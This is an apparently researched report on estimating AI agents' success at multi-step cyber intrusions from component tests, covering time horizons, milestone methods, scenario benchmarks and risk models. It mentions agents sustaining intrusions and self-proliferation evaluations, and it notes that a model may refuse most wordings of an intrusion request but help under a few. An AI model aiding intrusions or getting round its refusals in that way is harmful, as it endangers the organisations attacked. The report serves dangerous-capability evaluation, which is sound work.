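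None of the estimates Zhao counts as formal evidence showed a falling failure rate. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested a rising rate. In the newer data, the result depended on the source of the human completion times. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise.

The evidence for a rising rate is weak. It comes from a single-author preprint, whose author reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematical work. The analysis also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour, which METR's data can't confirm because no task appears at two lengths. The apparent rise might only mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao's negative finding is better supported, and leaves little basis for assuming that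 an agent becomes less likely to fail once it is well into an operation.

Repeated runs show that agents tend to fail on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were an independent coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

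Time horizons have other limits as a guide to harm pathways. METR's tasks are mainly self-contained software problems that a computer can score, and agents do worse on messier work. The original tasks also involved no interaction with other agents, so the results don't show how well an agent would avoid detection by a defender or recover from it.

The choice of tasks also affects the figures. When METR (2026) introduced a new set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can therefore no longer reliably measure how quickly the most capable models' success declines on longer tasks.

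METR does not report a 99% horizon, and measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Ord notes that this horizon is a twentieth as long under Hamilton's curve as under METR's, although both curves fit the data about equally well. Nobody knows how long an intrusion current agents could reliably carry out if they had to succeed on the first attempt.

### Most checks passed, few runs completed

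Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, provide a large example of the gap between partial and complete success. They generated 6,078 tasks, such as transforming data or producing a set of documents, for agents that operate a computer by typing commands. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese language model, attempted them. A program then ran an average of about 23 checks on each result, and the agent succeeded only if it passed all of them.

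The agent passed 89.4% of individual checks but fully succeeded in only 20.9% of completed runs. Of the runs that did not fully succeed, 54% failed just one or two checks. In many of these, the agent had produced the main file or finished the main work but entered a wrong value, broken a minor requirement or left out a secondary file.

This result fits the product model in direction but not in size. If each check had been an independent step with an 89.4% chance of success, the agent would have passed all 23 about 8% of the time. It did so more than twice as often. Part of the difference may come from tasks with fewer checks than average, which are easier to complete. Another likely reason is that failures cluster, because one mistake can cause several checks to fail in the same run while other runs contain no mistakes. A missing file, for example, would fail the check that it exists and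 every check on its contents.

The results also show that retries can add little. On a sample of 100 FACET tasks, the agent succeeded in 27% of single attempts and solved 35% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, it would have solved about 61%. The agent seems to have failed repeatedly on the same tasks, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests.

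Retries helped much more on another set of tasks. With the same model and software, the agent succeeded in 57% of single attempts on a sample from TerminalWorld, a set of tasks drawn from recordings of people's command-line work. Given three attempts, it solved 82% of the tasks, not far below the 92% expected if the attempts were independent. An evaluator therefore can't assume that retries will help as much in an intrusion as they do on another kind of task.

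The 89.4% refers to checks, not component tests. A check is a requirement that the finished work must meet, whereas in a component test the agent carries out a piece of the work. Some checks may be trivial, or may even pass before the agent does anything, because Shi and colleagues required only that the untouched starting state fail the test as a whole. They warn against using the share of checks passed as an alternative measure of performance, because checks differ in importance.

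The agent in FACET also worked from its own earlier results throughout, so an early mistake could spoil everything that depended on it. If component tests of the same work had started from prepared states, the agent might have scored higher than 89.4% on them and still completed only 20.9% of the runs.

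## The case that joining the steps is a skill of its own

The product model predicts that an agent that never fails a step will never fail the whole task, because 1 multiplied by itself is still 1. People who regard joining the steps as a separate skill reject this prediction. In a component test, someone else has already chosen the step, gathered what the agent needs and defined what counts as finished, but in a continuous run the agent has to do all of that itself.

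A small change to the formula expresses the claim. Let p be the chance of success at each step, and let j be the chance of getting properly from one step to the next. The six steps of the intrusion have five joins, so:

probability of the whole = p⁶ × j⁵

An agent with perfect component scores (p = 1) and an 80% chance of succeeding at each join (j = 0.8) completes the intrusion 33% of the time. Component tests don't measure j directly, because each test starts after one join and ends before the next.

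### What happens between the steps

In a test of step 2, the agent is told to find a flaw in a particular program. In the full intrusion, it has to decide for itself what to do next. After surveying the company from outside, it might have 40 machines, a login page and a list of employees to choose from. If it picks a machine that has no connection to the customer records, its skill at finding flaws won't help it reach them.

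The agent also has to track the state of the operation. By step 5 it may have three passwords, control two machines and have ruled out a dozen others. If it forgets which password opened which machine, it will repeat work or lock itself out of an account.

Capture-the-flag challenges make it easy to judge whether a result is good enough, because the agent either has the hidden string or doesn't. But in a multi-step attack, an exploit that gives control of a machine for 30 seconds might pass a test of step 3 and still be too unreliable for step 4, so the agent must decide whether to improve it or carry on.

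A good result can still be useless if the agent doesn't record the details the next step needs. Suppose its notes from step 1 mention "an old web server" but leave out the version number. The agent then has to guess the version in step 2 or repeat part of the survey.

Each component test usually has its own limit on time or computing, whereas a continuous run has one limit for all the steps together. An agent that surveys every machine thoroughly may reach that limit at step 4, and one that rushes the survey may miss the easiest way in.

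Component tests rarely require an agent to know when to abandon a dead end, a skill related to budgeting. Persistence makes sense in a capture-the-flag challenge because the challenge has a solution, but a real machine may have no usable flaw, and an agent that keeps looking for one will never get to the next machine.

Finally, the agent has to keep earlier steps from spoiling later ones. A clumsy exploit in step 3 could crash the machine that step 4 depends on, or alert a defender who shuts the agent out in step 5. Errors in the agent's record of the run can also cause later mistakes, as in the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

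Evaluators have some choice over what counts as a step and what as a join. They could write a component test in which an agent chooses which of 40 machines to attack, and choosing a target would then count as a component. But if the component tests don't cover decisions like this, passing all of them doesn't show whether the agent can make those decisions.

### An experiment with blocks

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured what models could do on subtasks, used the results to predict how well the models should do on a larger task, and compared that prediction with their actual performance. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025.

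The models worked with three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but the readings were noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging 16 readings of an 8-centimetre block cuts the typical error from 0.8 centimetres to 0.2.

In the simplest composite task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The matching subtask was to estimate the height of a single block. To make the prediction, the researchers took the true heights and added errors drawn from the model's own results on the subtask. They then picked the two blocks that looked tallest and repeated this 10,000 times. They scored each model with:

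goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (predicted − random)

The score for this task is calculated from the average heights of the model's towers, the predicted towers and towers made from randomly chosen blocks. If the random towers average 15 centimetres, the predicted towers 16.8 and the model's towers 16.2, the score is (16.2 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15), or 0.67. A score of 1 would mean that the model used its measuring ability fully, even if that ability was poor.

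Another task gave the model the heights and asked it to divide all the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. A harder version also required it to build the towers. Any action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and there was a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks. Separate subtasks tested whether the model could list the possible arrangements, work out their heights, pick the best one and build an arrangement it was given.

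No model clearly reached a score of 1 on either task that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that their shortfall could have been chance, but most of the others fell short on at least some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build something afterwards than when it only had to estimate the block's height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers from the readings it had. The equivalent in the intrusion example would be going ahead with a survey that the model had itself judged inadequate.

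GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building an arrangement they were given, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built as well within the larger task as they did in isolation, so joining the steps didn't always lower performance.

A longer conversation could have caused the decline by itself. To check, the researchers had the Gemini models estimate each block in turn and then build the towers, all in one conversation. This conversation was at least as long as the one in the composite task, yet the models generally did better, often about as well as their isolated subtask scores predicted. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sometimes did worse in long conversations. This is good evidence for the integration view, because the same models, with the same abilities, did better when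 the researchers divided up the work for them.

Everitt and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to use an ability, since the models nearly always had the right general approach. They also found that the models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and that this order did not closely follow their ability on the subtasks. A separate trait would produce this pattern, but eight models and one simple environment are a small basis for concluding that one is involved.

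Evaluators should be less reassured when a model has an ability but doesn't use it than when it lacks the ability, because an attacker can tell the model to measure everything ten times, and a developer can train it to be more thorough. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its performance improved, though not to the predicted level. They also suggest that training models to finish quickly and keep their answers short may discourage careful measurement. If so, the weakness could shrink as developers train models for long tasks. The experiment excluded models trained to reason before answering because they often invented the environment's responses. Its results may therefore not apply to the reasoning models that developers now use as agents.

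### Earlier evidence from questions and web pages

Researchers noticed a similar problem in question answering before agents were common. A model might correctly name a novel's author and say where that writer was born, but fail when asked for the birthplace of the novel's author. Albayaydh and colleagues credit Press and colleagues (2023) with documenting this "compositionality gap", the difference between success on separate sub-questions and success on the question that combines them. Albayaydh and colleagues add that making models larger did not by itself close the gap.

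Trip planning shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. In results collected by Albayaydh and colleagues, GPT-4 met every requirement in only 0.6% of travel plans, although it met individual requirements far more often. It lost track of the overall task while working on one part, or lost track of requirements it had already handled. Stronger reasoning models raised the success rate to about 10%, and the best combination of a model and external checking software reached about 65%. Because the software judged whether a plan was good enough, the 65% figure measures the combined system, not the model alone.

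Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with agents in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*. They built 50 combined tasks, each joining two to eight simple tasks on simulated web pages, such as ticking boxes, entering a password or closing a window. The instructions were just the original ones linked by "and then". An agent succeeded only if it completed every part in order.

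The researchers tested agents that ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and learned from examples in their prompts. They compared these agents with much smaller models trained on the simple tasks. Neither group saw examples of the combined tasks.

| Type of agent | Simple tasks | Combined tasks | Combined tasks, instructions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples (average) | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
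| Trained on the simple tasks (average) | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |
| Best trained model | 95.2% | 61.5% | 34.3% |

The prompted agents did better on the component tasks but worse on the full task, so ranking the two groups by component scores would have put them in the wrong order by end-to-end capability.

Ordinary accumulation of errors can't easily explain such a large drop. An agent with an independent 94% chance of completing each simple task would complete 88% of pairs and 61% of chains of eight, and most of the combined tasks were pairs. Reversing the instructions, as in "do B after doing A", left the work unchanged but required the agent to work out the order. Success fell in both groups, more sharply among the trained models.

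The type of join also seems to have mattered more than the number. The best prompted agent, which used GPT-4 and criticised its own plans, completed 57% of combinations of three easy tasks and 58% of combinations of four to eight. But it completed only 12% of combinations that moved from one page to another, such as logging in and then using an email program. The best trained model completed about 70% of the same tasks. These comparisons are rough because the longest group and the page-changing group had only five combined tasks each.

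Furuta and colleagues suspected that the prompts fitted the simple tasks too closely. The agents had seen examples of one short job at a time and often skipped steps when given several. Even in 2023, a large part of the gap also depended on which model the evaluator used. The self-criticising agent completed 28.7% of the combined tasks with GPT-3.5 and 56.0% with GPT-4.

### Evidence from newer agents

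In a 2025 study summarised by Albayaydh and colleagues, web agents' success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same tasks were placed inside a longer history of interactions, even though the agents still had the information they needed. They mostly lost track of the original goal and repeated unproductive actions. Agents therefore still had trouble tracking state and abandoning dead ends two years after the experiments on combined web tasks.

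Agents have also improved on whole tasks. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, success rose in roughly 18 months from about 14% to 61.7% for one specialised system. People succeed about 78% of the time. Albayaydh and colleagues attribute the progress partly to software with separate parts for planning, carrying out actions and storing information. This suggests that engineers can supply some of the integration a model lacks. But WebArena has no scores for the component steps of its tasks, so the improvement could come from doing individual steps better, joining them better, or both.

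A low score on a combined task does not by itself show that a model has trouble joining the steps. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten recent models use more powerful tools than a job requires. The model first chose a "skill", a written set of instructions for a type of job. In a separate test, the researchers assigned it the right skill and asked which tools it would use. Claude Opus 4.7 made exactly the right choice 54.8% of the time in the first test and 26.1% in the second. Li and colleagues report its end-to-end success as 14.3%, which is 54.8% multiplied by 26.1%. Their lowest figure, 6.4% for GPT-5.4, is also the product of its two scores. The low scores on the parts therefore explain the whole result without a separate integration skill.

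### Irregular's argument for scenario tests

Irregular applies the integration argument to cyberattacks. It divides tests into single tasks, paths that follow one branch of an attack, and campaigns with several possible routes. It argues that solving isolated tasks and sustaining an intrusion show different capabilities, and that orchestration is what makes an attacker capable. Orchestration includes updating a picture of the network, choosing techniques to suit it, and keeping to a coherent plan.

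Its CyScenarioBench therefore uses simulated company networks with monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees, some easier to fool than others. In some scenarios the model has to extract a password from a recording of a meeting. The evaluators look for failures such as taking the wrong branch, pursuing a plan that leads nowhere or acting on a mistaken belief about the network's state.

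Irregular's strongest evidence is that models in late 2025 did well on narrow tasks but struggled in realistic environments. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best scores on Cybench, a public set of security challenges, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. On Irregular's own hard tasks, success went from almost zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Yet in larger environments the same generation of models had trouble planning over long periods, remembering the network and recovering from errors. They often wrote correct commands but couldn't work out what to test next when a path was blocked.

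Irregular gives numbers for the narrow tasks but not for the realistic environments, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. Some of the hard tasks required the model to chain several flaws together, so they already tested a little integration. Better supporting software was closing some of the gap, and Irregular warned against treating the remaining weaknesses as a stable source of security.

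Irregular sells evaluations, so it benefits if developers believe that ordinary benchmarks are inadequate. Its paper *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* promotes a "proprietary set" of tests that "go beyond standard benchmarks". Irregular has a good reason to keep the scenarios private, since models could otherwise learn the answers in training, but this also stops outsiders from checking them. Others have reached a similar view. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that several organisations, some of them companies with products to sell, were developing tests of offensive operations because static tests no longer captured how leading systems behave in realistic environments.

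Tests of single tasks overestimate the risk from a model that passes them but can't join the tasks together. Irregular draws the opposite conclusion, writing that such tests conceal integration failures and "therefore underestimate operational risk". The tests would underestimate the risk from a model that is mediocre at individual techniques but good at using them to find a way through a network.

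Irregular has since added a separate score for planning and orchestration to SOLVE+, its system for rating the difficulty of scenarios. When it introduced the system, Irregular also reported that models can now chain single tasks into full operations, and cited a swarm of agents that kept up an intrusion for several days. Integration may still be a separate skill that models acquired later than the others, but developers can't assume that a model released today lacks it because models in late 2025 did.

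### Telling a missing skill from its rivals

The gap between parts and wholes has two more ordinary explanations. Errors may simply accumulate, as in the product model, or the testers may have failed to elicit an ability that the agent has. Changing the test in specific ways would help to separate them:

| Change to the test | If integration is a missing skill | If errors accumulate | If elicitation was weak |
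|---|---|---|---|
| Use only steps that the agent always passes alone | It still often fails the whole | It nearly always completes the whole | It still often fails the whole |
| Add general help, such as a place for notes and an instruction to check results | Small improvement | Improvement only where the agent catches errors | Large improvement |
| Supply the plan and stopping points, but no intermediate results | Large improvement | Small improvement | Little improvement beyond what general help achieves |

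The block experiment counts against the view that end-to-end failures are just accumulated subtask errors, because the predictions already included each model's subtask errors. It also resembles the last row of the table. The models did better once the researchers told them what to do at each stage, though they still had to produce every estimate themselves. But the only general help the researchers gave was a few words of encouragement, and a better agent program might have closed the gap without a plan from them.

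The experiment on combined web tasks comes close to the first row, since the agents rarely failed the simple tasks. General help, in the form of self-criticism and replanning, still left a large gap. Prompts built around single tasks remain a plausible cause of that gap, so weak elicitation is harder to rule out than accumulated errors.

The line between eliciting a skill and supplying it is not always clear. Telling an agent to keep notes might bring out an ability it already has, whereas telling it which machine to attack next does part of the work for it. One way to tell the difference is to reuse the same help on a network the evaluator has never seen. If the agent completes the intrusion, it is doing the planning itself, but if the evaluator has to write new instructions for each network, the evaluator is still joining some of the steps.

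The cause of a low end-to-end score affects how long the score remains reassuring to someone deciding whether to release the model. If the cause is weak elicitation, someone could overcome it within days by writing better software around the same model. A model that lacks the skill of joining the steps might need further training, or help from a person who can plan the operation.

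## The case that the whole can be calculated from the parts

An agent that loses ground at every join between steps may still have a predictable chance of completing the whole. An evaluator could measure each step from the position in which the agent actually arrives at it. The success rate for step 3 would then already include the harm done by poor notes from step 2. For the six steps of the intrusion, the calculation would be:

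P(whole) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(2 | 1) is the chance that the agent completes step 2 once it has completed step 1. Unlike the simpler product pⁿ, this formula allows earlier steps to affect later ones, and it holds for any task with a single fixed route. Sceptics therefore accept the arithmetic, but they doubt that evaluators can measure the terms on the right-hand side, or that a harm pathway has only one route.

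### The milestone method

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), of Google DeepMind, built a method on this formula in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They wanted to estimate success rates too low to observe directly. An agent that completes a task once in 400 runs will need 400 runs, on average, to produce a single success, and each run may take hours. Their method works as follows:

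1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order.
2. Run the agent repeatedly from the beginning and record how often it reaches the first milestone.
3. Start the agent from a prepared state at the first milestone and record how often it reaches the second.
4. Do the same for each remaining milestone.
5. Multiply the success rates.

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each. Its chance of completing the task is 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400. If the evaluators make 100 full runs, about five will pass the first milestone, and there is a 78% chance that none will complete the task. The evaluators would then estimate the success rate as zero. If one run succeeded, they would estimate it as 1%, four times the true rate.

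With the milestone method, the evaluators make 100 runs at each half of the task, for about the same total cost. They can expect around five successes in each half, and 5/100 × 5/100 gives the right answer, 0.25%. The typical error falls from about 0.5 percentage points to 0.16, which cuts the variance (the square of that error) to roughly a tenth. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows that splitting a task never increases the variance, as long as the agent can complete the task only by passing the milestones in order. Most of the benefit comes from the first few splits.

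Evaluators also have to decide where the prepared states come from. Phuong and colleagues used a human-written solution to the earlier part of the task, which contains none of the agent's mistakes. Evaluators can instead start each later milestone from one of the agent's own successful runs, which carries the agent's notes and mistakes forward.

### What to do when the agent never reaches a milestone

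If the agent fails every run at some milestone, Phuong and colleagues bring in a human expert. In their "expert best-of-N" method, the model writes N possible messages at each turn, and software sorts them from the most to the least probable according to the model. The expert reads down the list and picks the first message that seems likely to make progress. An expert who has to read further down is giving the agent more help, which the method measures in bits:

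cost of choosing message i = log₂(i(i + 1))

Choosing the first message adds 1 bit, the second about 2.6, the third about 3.6 and the tenth about 6.8. Phuong and colleagues convert the total into a chance of success by halving the chance for every bit, so choosing message i multiplies it by 1/(i(i + 1)). If the expert picks the first message on three turns and the third message on a fourth, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or 1 in 96.

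The last resort uses a complete solution written by a person. The evaluators calculate the probability that the model would have written each successive word or word fragment of the solution's actions, then multiply these probabilities together. This counts only one way of doing the task, in one exact wording. If a solution has 200 fragments and the model gives each a 95% probability, the estimate is about 1 in 29,000, even if the model would nearly always have found a different solution that worked just as well. The true success rate could therefore be many times higher than the estimate.

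### Ten tasks with measurable success rates

To check these methods, Højmark and colleagues needed tasks that an agent completed often enough to measure its success rate directly. They chose ten, several adapted from a public set of questions for AI assistants, and ran them with GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5. In one task, the agent had to solve a puzzle in a text file to find the next file, and so on through five puzzles. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish. They also made 100 runs at each milestone, starting those at later milestones from the agent's own successful runs.

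They graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the correct answer at every milestone, in order. The milestone estimates were then close to the measured rates, which lay within the method's 97.5% confidence interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate lay outside the interval on seven of the ten, and was higher than the estimate each time. Five of the tasks show the range of results:

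| Task | Calculated from milestones | Measured, strict grading | Measured, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow five puzzles through a set of folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of refrigerant | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

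Two of the seven misses were smaller than two percentage points and could easily be due to chance in a sample of 100 runs, but the gaps on the folder and refrigerant tasks are far too large for that.

The agents often reached the right answer without passing the milestones as planned. In one calculation, the researchers expected the agent to work in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. Another milestone had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier work still had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing correctly. Sometimes an agent gave the output of a long program without having run it. In other cases, the agent missed a milestone only because it forgot to submit work it had already done.

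An attacker cares only about the final result, so the second kind of grading is more relevant to safety. Under that grading, the method's estimates are also too low, which is the dangerous direction for an error. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should have suited the method. An intrusion offers many more routes, and a more capable agent is likely to find more of them. The milestone method should work best when the steps have an almost fixed order, as in downloading wallet software, creating a wallet and then generating an address for it.

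The strict results support calculating the whole from the parts. They are also consistent with the view that joining the steps is hard, because the later runs started from the agent's own work, so any trouble joining the steps had already lowered the measured success rates. An evaluator can therefore account for that trouble in the calculation without measuring it separately.

The estimate for the program task depended heavily on the prepared state from which the second milestone began. Only seven of 100 runs reached the first milestone, and all seven had produced poor code. Runs that continued from this code rarely succeeded, which gave the estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The measured rate under strict grading was 1%, ten times the first estimate and about a quarter of the second.

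### Why help in bits does not convert into a success rate

Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates had little connection with the measured rates and were far too low. In the simplest task, the agent had to submit the number 1, then keep doubling it and submitting the result through eight milestones. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%.

The formula counts at least one bit per turn, even when every message on the list would have been fine. An expert who accepts the first message eight times in a row has given no real help, yet the formula halves the agent's chance of success eight times, to 1 in 256, or 0.4%.

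A different conversion rate wouldn't solve the problem. Højmark and colleagues imagine an easy task with a low bit count and a hard task with a high one. They add trivial steps to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world". Each step raises the bit count but hardly changes the chance of success. Eventually the two tasks have the same bit count but still differ in difficulty, so no formula can turn that count into the right probability for both.

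The researchers also tried asking the expert how many of the listed messages would make progress, and using that share as the turn's success rate. With this method, an easy turn barely lowers the estimate for the whole task. The estimate was 98% for the doubling task, which is about right, but only 24% for the refrigerant task, which the agent solved 91% of the time.

### What an unbroken record of failure can show

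Some of Phuong and colleagues' tests produced no successes. In "Implement paper", one of several tasks meant to show whether a model could sustain and spread itself, two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, call such a record a clean sheet. They asked how many attempts an agent with a clean sheet could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%.

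The limit on attempts depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the start, the record supports a limit of 185 attempts, at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps all its progress, the limit is ten. An attempt is one try at one milestone, not at the whole task.

Both limits start from an agent with an 8.8% chance of success at every milestone. Such an agent would fail 40 times in a row about 2.5% of the time, so the record of 40 failures cannot rule it out at 97.5% confidence. If every failure means starting again, the agent needs four successes in a row. The chance that any given four consecutive attempts all succeed is about 1 in 16,600. Adding up that chance for every place the four could fall shows that the agent has less than a 1% chance of getting four in a row within 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.

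If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, however many failures come between them. Its chance of getting them is about 0.8% after ten attempts, passes 1% at the eleventh, and is above 99.9% after 185. The same 40 failures could therefore come from an agent that is almost harmless over 185 attempts or from one that is almost certain to succeed.

For an agent with a small chance p at each of k milestones, the chance of completing the task in B attempts is roughly:

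- B × pᵏ if each failure sends it back to the start;
- (B × p)ᵏ ÷ k! if it keeps its progress, where k! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 for four milestones.

With four milestones, making ten times as many attempts makes success about ten times as likely if the agent always starts again and about 10,000 times as likely if it keeps its progress, as long as the chances remain small. To show that the risk stays below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures in the first case and about 16 million in the second.

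An intruder who fails at a step usually loses some progress but not all of it. A stolen password remains useful after a failed attempt to reach the next machine, but an alert that makes the company change all its passwords can send the intruder back to step 1. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues account for such cases by dividing a task into segments, so that a failure erases only the agent's progress in the current segment.

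Their limits are mathematical results that apply only under certain conditions:

- the agent cannot skip a milestone or take another route;
- a failure costs the agent exactly as much progress as the model assumes;
- whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance at the next attempt is never higher than the rate in the tests;
- the prepared states in the tests are no harder to continue from than the states the agent reaches by itself.

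The 40 test runs don't check any of these conditions. Højmark and colleagues' agents did not meet the first on most of their tasks, and an agent that learns from its failures would not meet the third. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore present their figures for the Gemini record as a calculation that depends on these conditions, not as a finding about the models.

### When the steps share a hidden cause

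The third condition excludes hidden factors that persist throughout a campaign, as well as learning. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones, in which every attempt in a campaign succeeds if a single hidden factor is present and fails otherwise. Suppose the factor is present 10% of the time. An evaluator who tests each milestone separately, with a fresh start each time, will find a 10% success rate at both and multiply them to get 1%. The true chance of passing both is 10%, because an agent that passes the first is certain to pass the second.

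With six steps, the product would be one in a million, but the true chance would still be 10%. Real cases are probably less extreme. For example, a model might refuse to help with any step of an intrusion under most wordings of a request, but help with every step under a few wordings. Or a company's network might resemble one that the model handles well, which would make all the steps easier.

Starting later tests from states saved during the agent's own successful runs can solve this if the saved state includes the hidden factor, such as the wording of the request. The success rates at the later milestones will then be high, as they should be. This method doesn't help if the factor lies outside the saved state.

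Engineers who test safety-critical software face the same problem. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) that uses component tests to set an upper limit on risk without assuming that the components fail independently. Applied to the 40 failures, it shows only that the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is below about 9%. If the third condition holds, the limit is about 0.006%. Almost all of the reassurance comes from multiplying the milestone probabilities, and the test runs provide no evidence that multiplying them is valid.

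### Product, weakest step or difficulty score

If every step is necessary, the chance of completing the whole can't be higher than the chance of completing the weakest step. The two are equal in the example of the hidden cause, where the steps succeed or fail together. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole is the product of their chances. An evaluator who doesn't know how the steps are related could report both the product and the chance for the weakest step, which are 26% and 80% for six steps with an 80% chance each.

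The weakest-step rule suits evaluators who focus on bottlenecks, since only the weakest step affects the score. But this also means that the length of the task has no effect, so a pathway of 60 steps, each with an 80% success rate, would still score 80%.

SOLVE+, the scoring system by Irregular, combines difficulties instead of probabilities. People score each step from 0 upwards on five capabilities, such as reconnaissance and staying hidden, according to how hard the work would be for a human. A formula then combines the scores for the steps, s₁ to sₙ, with a separate score for planning and orchestration:

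SOLVE+ = orchestration ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses the exponentials. Subtracting n − 1 means that steps with zero difficulty add nothing. The hardest step affects the total most, but other hard steps raise it too. Doubling the number of equally hard steps adds about 0.7 points.

| Way of combining | Six equally hard steps | One hard step and five trivial ones |
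|---|---|---|
| Product (80% at each hard step) | 26% | 80% |
| Weakest step (80% at each hard step) | 80% | 80% |
| SOLVE+ before orchestration (3.0 for each hard step) | 4.7 | 3.0 |

Irregular demonstrates the system on a ten-step exercise based on the published methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The two hardest steps are collecting and extracting data from the first machine, which scores 3.0, and moving to a second machine, which scores 3.4. Both scores are in the "easy" range, which ends at 3.9. Irregular considers tasks in this range manageable for a newcomer to security research. The whole exercise scores 5.4, a level of difficulty that requires an experienced researcher.

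Orchestration accounts for less than half of that rise. Its score of 4.2 adds 0.84 points, so the ten steps come to about 4.6 without it. Under this formula, steps that are each easy for a newcomer can be too hard as a sequence, even without counting the planning.

The formula is a compromise between calculating the whole from its parts and treating integration as a separate skill. It gives integration a fixed weight by dividing the orchestration score by five, so a score of 10 can add at most two points. Irregular describes this cap as its best current estimate from its own data, but the introduction to SOLVE+ doesn't present those data. If integration is harder for AI models than for people, the formula will underestimate how hard long operations are for them.

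SOLVE+ also measures how hard a scenario would be for a person rather than giving a probability, and the same scenario may be harder or easier for a model. The total leaves out physical access and general programming, including most of the work of writing malware. Irregular calls the total coarse and reports the score for every step alongside it.

### Turning benchmark scores into estimates of harm

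A success rate on test tasks still has to be translated into the chance of a real attack. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked security experts to do this. The researchers described a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company and now needs to develop and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of succeeding at this step at 25% without AI. The researchers showed the experts five challenges from Cybench, in order of difficulty, and asked how the chance would change if the group had a model that could solve each one but nothing harder.

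The experts thought that the models of early 2025 would raise the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise it to 40–65%. The experts had discussed their answers in two groups, and the second range is wide mainly because the groups disagreed. One group thought that such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that the challenges were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. For a challenge that took the fastest human team about four hours, final estimates were 55–60% in the first group and 33% in the second.

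The experts were thus repeating the dispute over parts and wholes, and the method put numbers on their positions without showing which was right. The sample was also tiny, since only seven experts stayed to the end and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. The members of each group discussed their estimates before revising them, so a persuasive participant could account for some of the split.

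Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went on to model nine complete types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they estimated:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

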